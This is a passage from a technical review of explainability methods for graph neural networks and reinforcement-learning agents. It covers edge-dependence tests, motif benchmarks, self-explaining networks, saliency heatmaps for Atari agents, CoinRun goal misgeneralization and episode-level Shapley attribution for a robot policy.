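When a method measures contributions by removal, as SeeExplainer does, a combined effect larger than the sum of the separate effects suggests that the edges can replace each other. Chen and colleagues describe it as a sign that the edges work together. If either of two bonds is enough for a prediction, removing one doesn't change the score, but removing both lowers it by 0.8. If the prediction needs both bonds, removing either one lowers the score by 0.8, and so does removing both, so the combined effect is smaller than the sum.

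## Does a graph model's prediction depend on the graph's structure?

Most subgraph explanations contain edges, so it is easy to assume that the model used those edges. Topological dependence is the degree to which a prediction changes when the edges change and the node features stay the same. For a graph with edges A and node features X, an auditor can measure it as the average change over a set of altered edges A′:

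D = average over A′ of |f(A, X) − f(A′, X)|

The value depends on the alterations, much as a deletion score depends on the fill value. A model's prediction is completely independent of the edges only if D = 0 for every possible A′.

### Explaining a model that ignores its edges

Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't*, give molar mass as an example of a property that depends on a molecule's atoms but not on its bonds. Suppose a graph network has learned to add up the atomic masses and has set all its message weights to zero. For water, with one oxygen atom of mass 16 and two hydrogen atoms of mass 1, it outputs 18 whether or not the bonds are there. The explainers from the previous section give very different results for this model:

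| Method | Result for water |
|---|---|
| Edge gradient | 0 for both bonds |
| GNN-LRP | 16, 1 and 1 for the walks that stay at one atom, 0 for all walks along a bond |
| GNNExplainer | mask values that depend only on the penalties and the random start |
| PGExplainer | the same value for both bonds, which depends only on the penalties and the random start |
| SubgraphX, limited to two atoms | the oxygen, one hydrogen and the bond between them, with a score of 17 |

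SubgraphX includes the bond because it searches only connected subgraphs. Its score of 17 is correct for the two atoms, but the result doesn't show that the bond is irrelevant. GNNExplainer's size penalty should push both mask values down, but an auditor who asks for the highest-scored edge still gets one. GATT has a similar problem because it counts attention weights even if later layers discard everything passed along the edges.

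The edge gradient and GNN-LRP are correct here, but a zero gradient is weaker evidence in a non-linear model, where an edge may have no effect only because another edge duplicates its contribution.

A high score for a node feature does not rule out dependence on the graph's structure either, because the feature may have affected the output through a neighbouring node. Node features can also contain structural information, such as the number of bonds an atom has. If the auditor rewires the graph but keeps the old counts, they still give the model part of the original structure. The test then measures only how much the prediction depends on the edges themselves.

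### Changing the edges

In *No Metric to Rule Them All*, Coupette, Wayland and colleagues (2025) define three basic alterations to a graph: deleting all edges, connecting every pair of nodes, and randomising the edges. They train and tune a new model on each altered dataset, then compare scores over many random starts. If models do equally well with real and random edges, the real edges probably add no useful information beyond the node features. Because this method trains new models, it tests the dataset and the architecture. To learn about a deployed model, the auditor has to keep its weights fixed and change only its input.

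Deleting all edges also removes every message between nodes, which may be unlike anything in the training data. A less drastic change is to swap the ends of two edges, so that a–b and c–d become a–d and c–b. Every node keeps the same number of neighbours, so any change in the prediction comes from which nodes are connected.

*ASEHybrid* (2026) gives a condition for when edges can help prediction. It uses the conditional mutual information I(Y; E | X), the information that the edges E carry about the label Y beyond what the features X provide. If this is zero, even the best possible predictor gains nothing from the edges. A trained model may still use them, and its predictions may get worse as a result.

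A common way to test whether edges help a graph network is to compare it with a model that never receives them. *The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News* (2025) made this comparison on generated data. When clean features separated the classes, the edge-free network did as well as the graph networks. The graph networks were consistently better only when the features were weak or misleading, for example when the researchers made 20 per cent of them resemble the opposite class. High accuracy on a task with strong features is therefore not evidence that a graph model uses its edges.

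A graph network can also predict accurately without informative node features. In *Understanding When Graph Convolutional Networks Help* (2025), replacing all node features with random noise left a graph network's accuracy almost unchanged, at 0.859 compared with 0.853, while two classifiers that did not use the edges fell to nearly random performance. This is possible because 77.7 per cent of the edges connected nodes of the same class. A network trained on the noise can learn which class each labelled node's random vector belongs to, then recognise those vectors among the neighbours of other nodes. The edges were therefore enough for the task, but a network trained on the real features might still use those features.

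Features and edges often carry much of the same information. *Adaptive Node Feature Selection For Graph Neural Networks* (2025) compared models trained with random edges, no edges, noise as features, and features shuffled between nodes. On five of its eight datasets, the model without edges and the model with noise features both performed fairly well. For such data, comparing the accuracy of retrained models cannot show whether a particular model uses the features or the edges.

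An auditor can also search for the smallest edge change that flips a prediction:

minimise the number of edges added or removed, such that f(A′, X) gives a different class from f(A, X)

If removing a set of edges flips the prediction, the prediction depends on those edges. A search that finds no such set may have been too small. A graph with 100 edges has 100 single removals, 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, so trying every combination soon becomes impractical. But a search that stops at single removals would miss cases like the molecule with two nitro groups, where either group alone is enough to produce the prediction.

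### Networks that fit structure they should ignore

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues tested whether graph networks learn to ignore useless edges. In their artificial task, Node Sum, each graph had 20 nodes with random features and random edges, and the label depended only on the sum of the features. They also used two molecular datasets on which earlier work had found that a model without edges did best. They trained the same architecture twice on each dataset, once with the edges and once without.

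| Dataset | Accuracy with edges (%) | Accuracy without edges (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Node Sum | 94.5 | 97.5 |
| PROTEINS | 67.4 | 74.1 |
| ENZYMES | 55.2 | 64.1 |

The network with edges could have matched the one without them by setting its message weights to zero, but its accuracy was lower on all three datasets. The researchers also proved that even unlimited training data does not guarantee that a graph network learns to ignore useless edges.

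The edges do help on other tasks. In a larger comparison with four architectures, the edge-free model scored 72.8 per cent on the chemical dataset NCI1, while the graph networks scored between 76.5 and 80.5.

Part of the theory concerns regular graphs, in which every node has the same number of neighbours, r. For a one-layer linear network that fits its training data perfectly, the message weights end up as r times the weights on the node's own features. On a new graph where node j has dⱼ neighbours, the output is

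f = w · Σⱼ (1 + r·dⱼ) xⱼ

where w is the weight vector for a node's own features and xⱼ is the feature vector of node j. On any regular graph, all nodes count equally and the predicted class is the same as without edges. On a star with 20 nodes and r = 5, the centre counts 96 and every other node counts 6, so the centre's features can decide the class. In the experiments, a network trained on regular graphs with r = 5 was always right on other regular graphs, but its accuracy was only about 75 per cent on stars.

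This network has large message weights, but swapping the ends of edges would not change its output because the formula contains only the number of neighbours. The size of the weights is therefore a poor measure of how much the output depends on topology. An auditor who tried only such swaps would miss the failure on star graphs.

In the larger comparison, adding edges between nodes with few neighbours, which makes a graph more regular, improved all four architectures on all 11 datasets. On PROTEINS, the networks also did better with the modified graphs than with no edges, so the original edges may have contained useful information that the networks had failed to use. But the added edges also connected distant nodes more directly, which could explain some of the gain.

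*Position* (2025) argues that many graph benchmarks represent the underlying data poorly and that focusing too much on accuracy encourages overfitting. *Rethinking Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) proposes that message passing, by making the vectors of connected nodes more alike, helps the network fit the training graph but also makes it more dependent on that graph's particular edges, including noisy ones.

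### Planted motifs as the right answer

Many tests of graph explainers plant a motif, such as a five-node house, in a random graph and check whether the explainer finds it. This works only if the model uses the motif. Chaszczewicz summarises four problems that Faber and colleagues identified in 2021.

A model can predict one class by default. *DT+GNN* (2022) trained a network to tell houses from rings. The network was built from decision trees, so people can read its reasoning directly. It learned to recognize only houses and classified everything else as a ring. An explainer that highlights the ring gets a perfect score, although the ring played no part in the prediction.

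The motif may also contain more evidence than the model needs. The same kind of network identified nodes in a ring attached to a tree only by checking whether a node's neighbours had exactly two neighbours each. An explainer that correctly returned this evidence would score lower for leaving out the rest of the ring. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Himmelhuber et al., 2021) found a similar problem with the house motif. The model was about as certain with only the square or only the triangle as with the whole house, so the house was not the smallest sufficient explanation.

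A third problem is that a trivial method can find the motif without using the model. If the motif always surrounds the target node, returning the node's nearest neighbours will score well. Personalised PageRank may also score well. It ranks nodes by how often they are visited by a random walk that keeps restarting at the target.

Finally, if the model is bad at its task, it may never have learned to use the motif, so an explainer that fails to find the motif may be right.

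Faber and colleagues designed three artificial datasets to avoid these problems. An auditor can first change the edges of any planted motif and check that the prediction changes. Without this check, a high score may only show that the explainer is good at finding motifs. In *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023), for instance, PGExplainer still highlighted the motifs when explaining a deliberately biased model.

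Another option is to score explanations by the model's own behaviour. *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) did this for nine methods, including random ones, by testing whether their explanations were faithful and stable.

### Networks that produce their own explanations

A self-explaining graph network has an extractor, which scores the edges and selects a subgraph, and a classifier, which makes its prediction from that subgraph. The subgraph therefore serves as the explanation. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) proves that common training objectives favour "trivial explanations". If the network is always right and the extractor either keeps or drops each edge completely, these objectives are lowest exactly when the explanation is the smallest subgraph with the same predicted label.

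A second theorem shows that two different classifiers can have the same trivial explanations for every graph on which they agree. In the paper's example, one classifier checks whether a graph has at least one edge, and the other checks whether every node has a neighbour. Both answer yes for a triangle, and for both, a single edge is the smallest subgraph that also gets a yes. Other tests can tell them apart:

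| Test on a triangle | "Has an edge" | "Every node has a neighbour" |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest subgraph with the same label | any one edge | any one edge |
| Smallest subgraph that keeps the label whatever else is added back from the triangle | any one edge | any two edges |
| Fewest edge removals that change the label | 3 | 2 |

The second row describes prime implicant explanations, which are more informative but can take a great deal of computation. Azzolin and colleagues prove that a trivial explanation is also a prime implicant when a positive label depends only on whether a motif is present. For other tasks, a trivial explanation can be misleading. If a graph has three nodes and one edge, the second classifier outputs no because the third node has no neighbour. Yet any of the three nodes is a valid trivial explanation, since each has no neighbour once it is alone.

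Even on simple motif tasks, a trivial explanation can be sufficient without being necessary. For example, one of two nitro groups may be enough for the prediction, but it isn't necessary because the other would also be enough. To handle tasks that do not depend on motifs, the paper adds a second, readable channel that uses node features without edges. The combined model can rely on either channel or both, and it performed at least as well as ordinary self-explaining networks on three artificial and five real datasets.

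In practice, these networks may also select different edges when given their own explanations as input. A network that met the conditions of the first theorem would not do this, because the smallest subgraph with a given label contains no smaller one with that label. Real extractors usually give edges scores between 0 and 1, and *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to these scores. The first explanation weakens some edges, which changes the messages and therefore the node vectors. The extractor computes its edge scores from those vectors, so the scores change too.

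Tai and colleagues suggest that some edges keep their scores because the network has learned a stable signal to keep certain edges and drop others, while the scores of the rest depend mostly on their surroundings. When they tested this on the house-and-ring dataset, the planted edges were mostly stable, and most of the changes were among the other edges. A stronger penalty on explanation size made even the planted edges sensitive to their surroundings, and accuracy fell from about 95–97 per cent to 81 per cent at the strongest setting.

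Their correction runs the network a second time and lowers the scores of unstable edges:

new score = max(0, (1 − η · |first score − second score|) · first score)

With η = 1, an edge that scores 0.8 and then 0.3 ends up with 0.4, while one that scores 0.7 both times stays at 0.7 and now ranks above it. The correction improved explanation quality across several networks and datasets, and required about 4 to 6 per cent more computation. But a stable score doesn't prove that an edge matters, and the correction could wrongly penalise an edge that matters only in combination with another edge that the first explanation had weakened.

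### Explanations and physics in a power grid

In *Assessing Explanations of Graph Neural Networks for Dynamic Stability Assessment*, Sadric, Pütz and colleagues (2026) studied a safety application in which the connections clearly matter. They used 1,000 simulated power grids, each with 70 to 80 nodes. Half the nodes in a typical grid were inverters, which connect renewable power sources, and half were loads, which consume power. For each node, the models predicted the probability that the whole grid would stay within safe limits after a fault there.

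Two models that were given no edges explained about 63 per cent of the variance in stability, hardly more than linear regression. The best graph network explained 96.5 per cent. Integrated gradients and sampled Shapley values both ranked node type as the network's most important feature, while continuous quantities such as active power scored close to zero. Retraining supported this ranking. A network retrained on node types and line properties explained 90 per cent of the variance, but one retrained on only the continuous features and line properties explained 2 per cent.

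The network's predictions must depend on the types of a node's neighbours as well as on whether the node itself is an inverter, although the feature scores alone could suggest that only the node's own type matters. The edge-free models had the inverter label and all the other node features but did much worse, while a graph network given only the inverter label and the connections explained 81 per cent. Among the neighbours of the least stable loads, 84 per cent were inverters, compared with 50 per cent for loads in general. For extreme cases like these, the direct neighbours contributed more to the prediction than the node's own features.

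The researchers compared explanations with known physics on a simpler task, predicting active power in a standard test grid. The governing equation includes voltages and voltage angles at a node and its direct neighbours, but not reactive power. At one example node, integrated gradients correctly ranked voltage angle first and gave a shuffled dummy feature a score of zero. Over all nodes, though, reactive power ranked first. Sadric and colleagues attribute this to the model using the correlation of 0.72 between reactive and active power. This is plausible, but the equation cannot show whether the explanation is faithful to the model, because it describes only the grid. Planted motifs have the same limitation.

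They then tested edge changes on 150 grids. For each grid, they found the node with the lowest predicted stability and removed one power line at a time. They accepted a removal only if the grid stayed connected, its lowest predicted stability did not fall, and no node's predicted stability fell by more than 0.05. The best removal raised the predicted stability of the weakest node by about 45 per cent on average. More than 80 per cent of the total change in predictions occurred at the nodes on either end of the removed line and at their direct neighbours.

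These results show that the predictions depend on the edges, but not that removing the lines would make a real grid safer. The researchers did not simulate the modified grids, which would take hours per grid, and they present the search as a way to find candidates to simulate. Picking the highest of many predictions also tends to favour lines for which the model is too optimistic. Removing a line from a real grid would reroute power and change the node features. A realistic simulation therefore has to update those features, while a test of whether predictions depend on the edges has to keep them fixed.

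### Stability on malware and random graphs

A stable score does not imply a stable explanation. *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection* (Shokouhinejad, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) tests five explainers on graphs of computer programs, in which nodes are blocks of instructions and edges show which block can run next. The paper's detector was 94.7 per cent accurate on a collection of 2,146 malicious and 510 harmless programs, compared with 81 per cent for always answering "malicious".

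The researchers made 20 versions of each graph by removing a few nodes or edges, and kept those that the model classified the same way as the original and represented similarly. They then measured how much the explainers' scores for sufficiency and necessity varied across these versions. The variation was mostly small, especially for integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient. These three methods also had the best scores overall, and GNNExplainer had the worst.

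But two explanations can have equal scores and share no edges, so the study does not show that the highlighted code stayed the same or that the explainers agreed with each other. The scores also depended on how the researchers built a subgraph from the ranked edges. Taking the highest-scored edges often produced disconnected pieces. Starting from the top edge and adding only edges connected to it nearly doubled the model's accuracy on GNNExplainer's subgraphs for most subgraph sizes. The researchers did not compare the model with a detector that ignores edges, so they can't rule out that the model relied mainly on the instructions inside the blocks.

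In *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026) trained three types of graph network to distinguish two kinds of random graph with 300 nodes. One kind had links placed at random. In the other, each new node was more likely to link to nodes that already had many links, which produces a few highly connected hubs. All models reached 100 per cent accuracy, but GNNExplainer's importance scores for the node features changed with the number of layers, the size of the node vectors and the random seed. Graphs made by rewiring four real networks gave similar results.

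The features were a node's number of links, the average number of links of its neighbours, how often its neighbours link to each other, and its core number. The core number is the largest k for which the node belongs to a group whose members all have at least k links within the group. The researchers expected the number of links to matter most, because the two kinds of graph differ mainly in how that number is distributed. The core number and the neighbours' links often scored as high or higher, which the researchers counted against GNNExplainer.

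This objection is weaker than the finding about instability. In the graphs with hubs, each new node is added with three links, so almost every node has a core number of 3. Random graphs of the same size and density usually contain a large group of nodes with a core number of 4. A model could therefore tell the two kinds of graph apart by core number alone, and a high score for that feature might be correct. The model might not need the edges, since all four features describe the structure around each node.

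Changing the random seed also meant training a new model, which may have used different features. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the model or GNNExplainer caused the variation. An auditor can separate the two causes by running GNNExplainer several times on one trained model and comparing the variation between those runs with the variation between separately trained models.

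## Explaining the policies of reinforcement-learning agents

Reinforcement learning can train networks with different architectures, so the attribution methods available for a policy depend on its encoder, the part that processes observations. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes game-playing agents that researchers explained with Grad-CAM. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares five agents on the same video game, only one of which is based on a transformer. An auditor could apply attention rollout to that agent but not to one with a purely convolutional encoder, even though both learned the same task.

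### An action, a value and an outcome

Many agents have two outputs. The actor gives a probability for each possible action, and the critic estimates the value of the current state s, which is the reward that the agent can expect from then on:

V(s) = E[ r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + … ]

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives twenty steps later counts as 0.82. Other agents estimate Q(s, a), the expected reward after taking action a in state s, and choose the action with the highest Q-value.

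An explanation can therefore have three different targets:

| Target | What the auditor measures | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The action chosen now | action probabilities or Q-values | change one observation and compare the outputs |
| The estimated value of the state | the critic's output | change one observation and compare the estimates |
| The outcome of the episode | total reward or success | change observations, let the agent act on, and measure the whole episode |

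Suppose a warehouse robot with a low battery is driving down an aisle towards both its delivery point and a charging station. Hiding the battery gauge for one step leaves the action unchanged, because the robot should drive straight on whether or not it needs to charge. The critic's estimate may rise, because a robot with a full battery is more likely to finish. If the gauge stays hidden, the robot drives past the charging station and runs out of power before it delivers anything. A heatmap for the current action would give the gauge a score near zero, although the delivery depends on it.

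### Blurring part of the screen

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) blurs one small region of the screen at a time to explain agents that play old video games. The agents have four convolutional layers with width-3 filters and stride 2, followed by a recurrent layer that serves as memory. The last convolutional layer reduces an 80-by-80-pixel screen to a 5-by-5 grid, so Grad-CAM at that layer would be too coarse to separate a ball from a nearby paddle. Blurring avoids this limit because it needs only the agent's outputs.

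For a screen image I, a blurred copy A and a mask M that is strongest at pixel (i, j) and fades out around it, the altered image is

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

The scores for the actor and the critic are

S_actor(i, j) = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

S_critic(i, j) = ½ ( V(I) − V(I′) )²

where u is the list of logits for the actions. Greydanus and colleagues computed the scores at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 altered images per screen.

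The actor's score does not show which action became more likely, and it can be high even when no probability changes. If a blur raises the logits of two actions from 2 and 1 to 5 and 4, the softmax probabilities stay the same, but the score is 9. The researchers used logits because the resulting heatmaps were sharper.

To test a heatmap method, researchers trained agents to copy an expert player and added a row of extra pixels to the screen. For some agents, these pixels encoded the expert's most likely action. For the control agents, they were random. Both kinds of agent played equally well and looked alike, but the heatmaps clearly highlighted the extra pixels only for the agents that could use them. Among 31 students who watched videos of both, the share who judged the control agent to be more robust rose from 35.5 to 58.1 per cent when they also saw the heatmaps. An auditor who already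 suspected that an agent relied on the extra pixels could test this more directly by scrambling them and watching the agent play.

The researchers' interpretation of a Pong agent is less certain. Shortly before the agent's winning shot, the heatmap highlighted its own paddle but not the ball. They concluded that the agent had memorised a series of moves that works against one predictable opponent. But the method blurs only the current frame, and the agent also keeps information from earlier frames, which may have been enough to predict the ball's path. In a separate test, the policy was most sensitive to changes in its memory just before the ball reached the paddle, which is consistent with this alternative. Changing the opponent's behaviour would have helped decide between the two explanations.

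### Scores for one particular action

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, wanted heatmaps that explain the chosen action and not every change in the agent's outputs. Their method, SARFA, first turns the Q-values into relative preferences with a softmax and measures how much the preference for the chosen action â falls when a feature is removed:

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

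Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

It then applies a softmax to the other actions alone and uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence D to measure how far the removal changes the preferences among them. The final score combines both parts:

K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2·K·Δp / (K + Δp)

A feature scores highly if removing it makes the chosen action less attractive without changing how the other actions compare with each other. In one of the paper's examples, a chess engine moves a bishop to trap two pieces, and a knight protects the bishop. Removing White's queen makes every move worse, while removing a certain black pawn makes a different bishop move better. The table uses invented Q-values for a similar position with three possible moves, whose values are 2.08, 0 and 0 before any piece is removed.

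| Piece removed | New Q-values | Fall in Q of the chosen move | Half the squared change in probabilities | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1.08, −1, −1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Knight | 0.69, 0, 0 | 1.39 | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| Pawn | 2.08, 1.95, 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.43 |

An older method called object saliency uses the fall in Q, which wrongly highlights the queen. Scoring by the change in probabilities puts the pawn above the knight. SARFA gives the queen a score of zero and ranks the knight first, only slightly above the pawn. With two equally good alternatives, D cannot exceed 0.69, so K cannot fall below 0.59 and the correction stays small. The correction can be larger in a real chess position, which has many more legal moves.

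It is also debatable whether the pawn should score low. It plays no part in the trap, but it is one reason the engine rated this move so much higher than the other one.

Puri and colleagues gave forty chess players fifteen puzzles, with one kind of heatmap or none. The players solved 72.4 per cent with SARFA, 56.7 per cent without a heatmap, 40.8 per cent with the scores of Greydanus's group and 24.6 per cent with object saliency. The paper's text describes object saliency as marginally better than no heatmap, which contradicts these figures. The study shows that heatmaps can hinder people even when the engine has found the right move. It does not measure faithfulness, because a heatmap could help a player by highlighting pieces that the engine barely used.

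### Testing claims drawn from heatmaps

By 2019, researchers often used heatmaps to support claims about what an agent had learned. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 such claims in 11 of them. All 46 assumed that the agent was focusing on the highlighted regions, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

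"Exploratory Not Explanatory: Counterfactual Analysis of Saliency Maps for Deep Reinforcement Learning" proposes that every claim based on a saliency map should name the highlighted objects, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and the resulting behaviour. A researcher can then change the state of the game and check whether the claim still holds. Moving an enemy within the game produces a screen that could occur in normal play, whereas blurring pixels may not.

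Atrey and colleagues tested three claims about agents that play the games Breakout and Amidar. They used three kinds of heatmap: Jacobian maps, computed from the gradient of the outputs with respect to the pixels; perturbation maps, made by blurring parts of the image; and object maps, made by masking whole objects.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and good agents often dig a tunnel through it. The heatmap highlighted the tunnel, which suggested the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. But when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the highlighting became weaker on one side and stronger on the other. Mirroring the bricks, the ball and the paddle together did not restore the original pattern. The highlighting therefore depended on the tunnel's position as well as its presence.

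In Amidar, the agent walks along a grid of paths while avoiding enemies, and the heatmaps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the agent itself. The researchers occasionally reset the displayed score, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, often because it died early, yet the highlighting of the score hardly differed from normal play. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in highlighting was only 0.04 to 0.27.

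The third claim was that the Amidar agent attends more to enemies as they approach. For one of the five enemies, the correlation between distance and highlighting was −0.275 in normal play, but only −0.028 when the researchers moved the enemies themselves. The effect of distance was close to zero for all five.

The researchers concluded that heatmaps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but do not explain it. This is fair, although the heatmaps did not fail all three tests in the same way. In Amidar, the heatmap correctly marked the score as important, but only the closed-loop test showed how much it mattered. In the other two tests, the researchers measured changes in the heatmaps, not in how the agent played. An agent could still aim at a shifted tunnel or avoid a nearby enemy while the heatmap changes unpredictably, so these results weaken the heatmaps as evidence for the claims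 about behaviour but don't show that those claims are false.

### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a game in which the agent must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

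*Understanding RL Vision*, an earlier heatmap study of a convolutional CoinRun agent, had made the coin look important. It coloured the parts of the screen that raised or lowered the critic's estimate. Coins raised it, while buzzsaws and enemies lowered it. The researchers tested the buzzsaw finding by editing the network's weights to make the agent blind to buzzsaws. Deaths by buzzsaw rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent of levels, while other failures hardly changed. They did not test the coin in this way, and when the coin was later moved, this agent also ran past it.

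The heatmap was not necessarily wrong. In the training levels, the coin, the wall and the right-hand end always appeared together, so a coin on the screen was a reliable sign that the agent was about to succeed. A highlighted coin can show that its pixels affect the critic's estimate in such a scene. It cannot show whether the agent would go to the coin if it were somewhere else, because no training level contains that choice. Only levels that separate the possible goals can do so:

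| Level | Agent that seeks the coin | Agent that seeks the wall | Agent that moves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin next to the end wall | gets the coin | gets the coin | gets the coin |
| Coin in the middle | goes to the coin | runs on to the wall | runs on to the wall |
| Coin in the middle, end wall that the agent can pass | goes to the coin | stays at the wall | passes through the wall |

Langosco and colleagues ran the last of these tests, and the agent reached the wall 114 times and passed through it every time. The critic, however, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. On 950 images from different parts of the levels, the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on those estimates, and a gradient heatmap highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. The actor had therefore learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the wall. An auditor who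 explained only the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour, even with a perfectly faithful heatmap.

A heatmap of the actor might have raised suspicion if the coin had scored near zero. But the coin could also score low for an agent that seeks it, since the agent would need only the wall to work out where to go in a training level. Deleting the coin from that level has the same problem.

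Success rates can also mislead. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, only slightly more than a baseline agent's 55.50 per cent. Many coins lie on or near the route to the end, so an agent can collect them by accident.

More varied training reduced the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the Langosco group's agent. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the level could find them anywhere in the level.

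### Heatmaps over the course of training

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took measurements throughout training instead of inspecting a few screens. They summed the scores of all pixels belonging to an object, such as the ball or the paddle, and averaged the result over a fixed set of 50 observations. Repeating this at intervals shows when the agent begins to rely on each object. Because the observations stay the same, any change must come from the network's weights, which helps to rule out heatmaps that merely trace edges in the image.

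Beylier and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation and repeated their main results with gradient and perturbation methods. They compared four learning algorithms on Atari games, different rewards in a custom version of Pong, and simulated human bodies that receive both visual and bodily signals. The heatmaps showed differences between algorithms, unintended strategies that the rewards had encouraged, and too much reliance on redundant senses. The researchers linked these patterns to differences in behaviour, for instance by changing the colours of the bricks in Breakout and measuring how well the agents performed.

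This answers much of the criticism from 2019, but the researchers have to list the objects in advance. A summary limited to the ball, the paddle and the bricks would have left out the extra pixels that revealed the expert's action.

### Attributions that agree on the customer but not on the reason

Afifi (2026), in *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, studied policies that plan delivery routes for 50 customers one stop at a time, under constraints such as vehicle capacity and delivery times. The study compared three encoders, one based on attention and two on graphs. All three received the same kinds of training, so the comparison separates the effects of the encoder from those of the task better than most.

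Three backward-pass attribution methods (gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT) did almost equally well on a deletion test. Changing the customer that the gradient method scored highest altered the next stop in about 46 to 52 per cent of steps, and the three methods' averages were within 2 percentage points of each other. But they gave the highest scores to different constraints. For the attention encoder, the gradient method assigned about 60 per cent of the total score to capacity and demand, while integrated gradients put time windows first with over 40 per cent. DeepLIFT gave the largest share to the running state of the route, such as the remaining capacity.

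Afifi concludes that equally faithful explanations can give different reasons for the same decision. The deletion test supports a narrower conclusion, because it changes whole customers rather than kinds of constraint. Two methods that pick the same customer get the same result even if one attributes the decision to the size of the order and the other to the delivery time. An auditor could find out which is right by relaxing only the time windows, then only the demands, and seeing which change alters the route.

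Randomising the weights also affected the encoders differently. Changing the top customer altered the next stop 1.7 times as often in the trained attention policy as in a randomised copy, compared with 3.5 to 4.2 times for the graph policies. Afifi takes this as a sign that the attention policy's scores come partly from its architecture. The attention policy's ratio could also be lower because the randomised copy was switching between stops with almost equal probabilities, since the change lowered the log-probability of its chosen stop by only 0.01 on average.

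The explanations also varied between training runs. When policies differed only in their random seed, their explanations ranked the same customer as most important about half the time. As with the random-graph classifiers, the cause may be real differences between the trained models rather than unstable attribution methods.

### Attribution to the success of an episode

The three methods in the routing study each explain a single step, whereas *IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) attributes the success of a whole episode. It studies OpenVLA-OFT, a robot policy that receives images from two cameras, the state of the robot's body and a written instruction. The paper does not describe the policy as trained by reinforcement learning, but the policy acts in a loop with its environment, which raises the same problem.

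The method first divides a successful episode into phases at the points where the robot's movements change. Each combination of a phase and an input, such as the wrist camera in phase 2, is a block. To measure the blocks, the method replaces some of them with an average input, or with an empty text for the instruction, and runs the episode again from the start. The robot then sees the consequences of its altered actions. Each block's score is its Shapley value, with the probability of success as the payoff:

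v(B) = probability of success when only the blocks in B keep their real inputs

With five phases and four inputs there are 20 blocks and over a million possible combinations. The method samples 128 random orders of the blocks, which still takes 2,688 simulated episodes per task.

The most important input changed between phases in 25 of 30 simulated tasks. In one group of tasks, the instruction mattered most near the start, and the wrist camera and body state became more important later. Averaging over the episode would have hidden these changes.

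Kim and Park then ran a deletion test that measured how far the robot's success fell as they replaced the top-ranked blocks. A higher score is better here, unlike in the usual deletion test.

| Ranking of blocks | Deletion (success lost) | Insertion (success regained) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values for the episode | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Replacing one block at a time | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Change in the immediate action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
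| Random | 0.278 | 0.005 |

Ranking blocks by the immediate change in the action worked much better than ranking them at random, but clearly worse than ranking them by the episode's outcome. Most of the improvement from using the outcome comes from the closed loop, since replacing one block at a time and rerunning the episode did about as well on deletion as the Shapley values, with far fewer runs. The Shapley values did better only on insertion, where all scores were low. Both closed-loop rankings also benefited somewhat from using the same replacement inputs and measure of success as the test.

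Later inputs could sometimes make up for missing earlier ones. Among pairs of blocks that seemed partly redundant, the later block added 0.025 to the probability of success when the earlier block was intact and 0.082 when the earlier block was missing. The robot could also succeed without returning to its original path. An auditor who compared only the movements would have mistaken some of these detours for failures.

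The results cover one policy in simulation, and each analysis starts from one successful episode. They also don't show which part of an input the robot used. If the wrist camera matters in phase 2, the auditor still needs a heatmap or further tests to find out which object in the image matters.

### Surrogate policies

Another approach is to train a simple model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the agent, and then inspect that model. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) let a trained agent play 1,000 episodes, recorded its action in every state, and fitted a tree to these records. An earlier version, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026), used only states near the boundary between two actions, which left just 36 examples for a game with nine actions.

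The usual score for such a surrogate is the share of states in which it chooses the same action as the original policy:

fidelity = (number of states with the same action) / (number of states)

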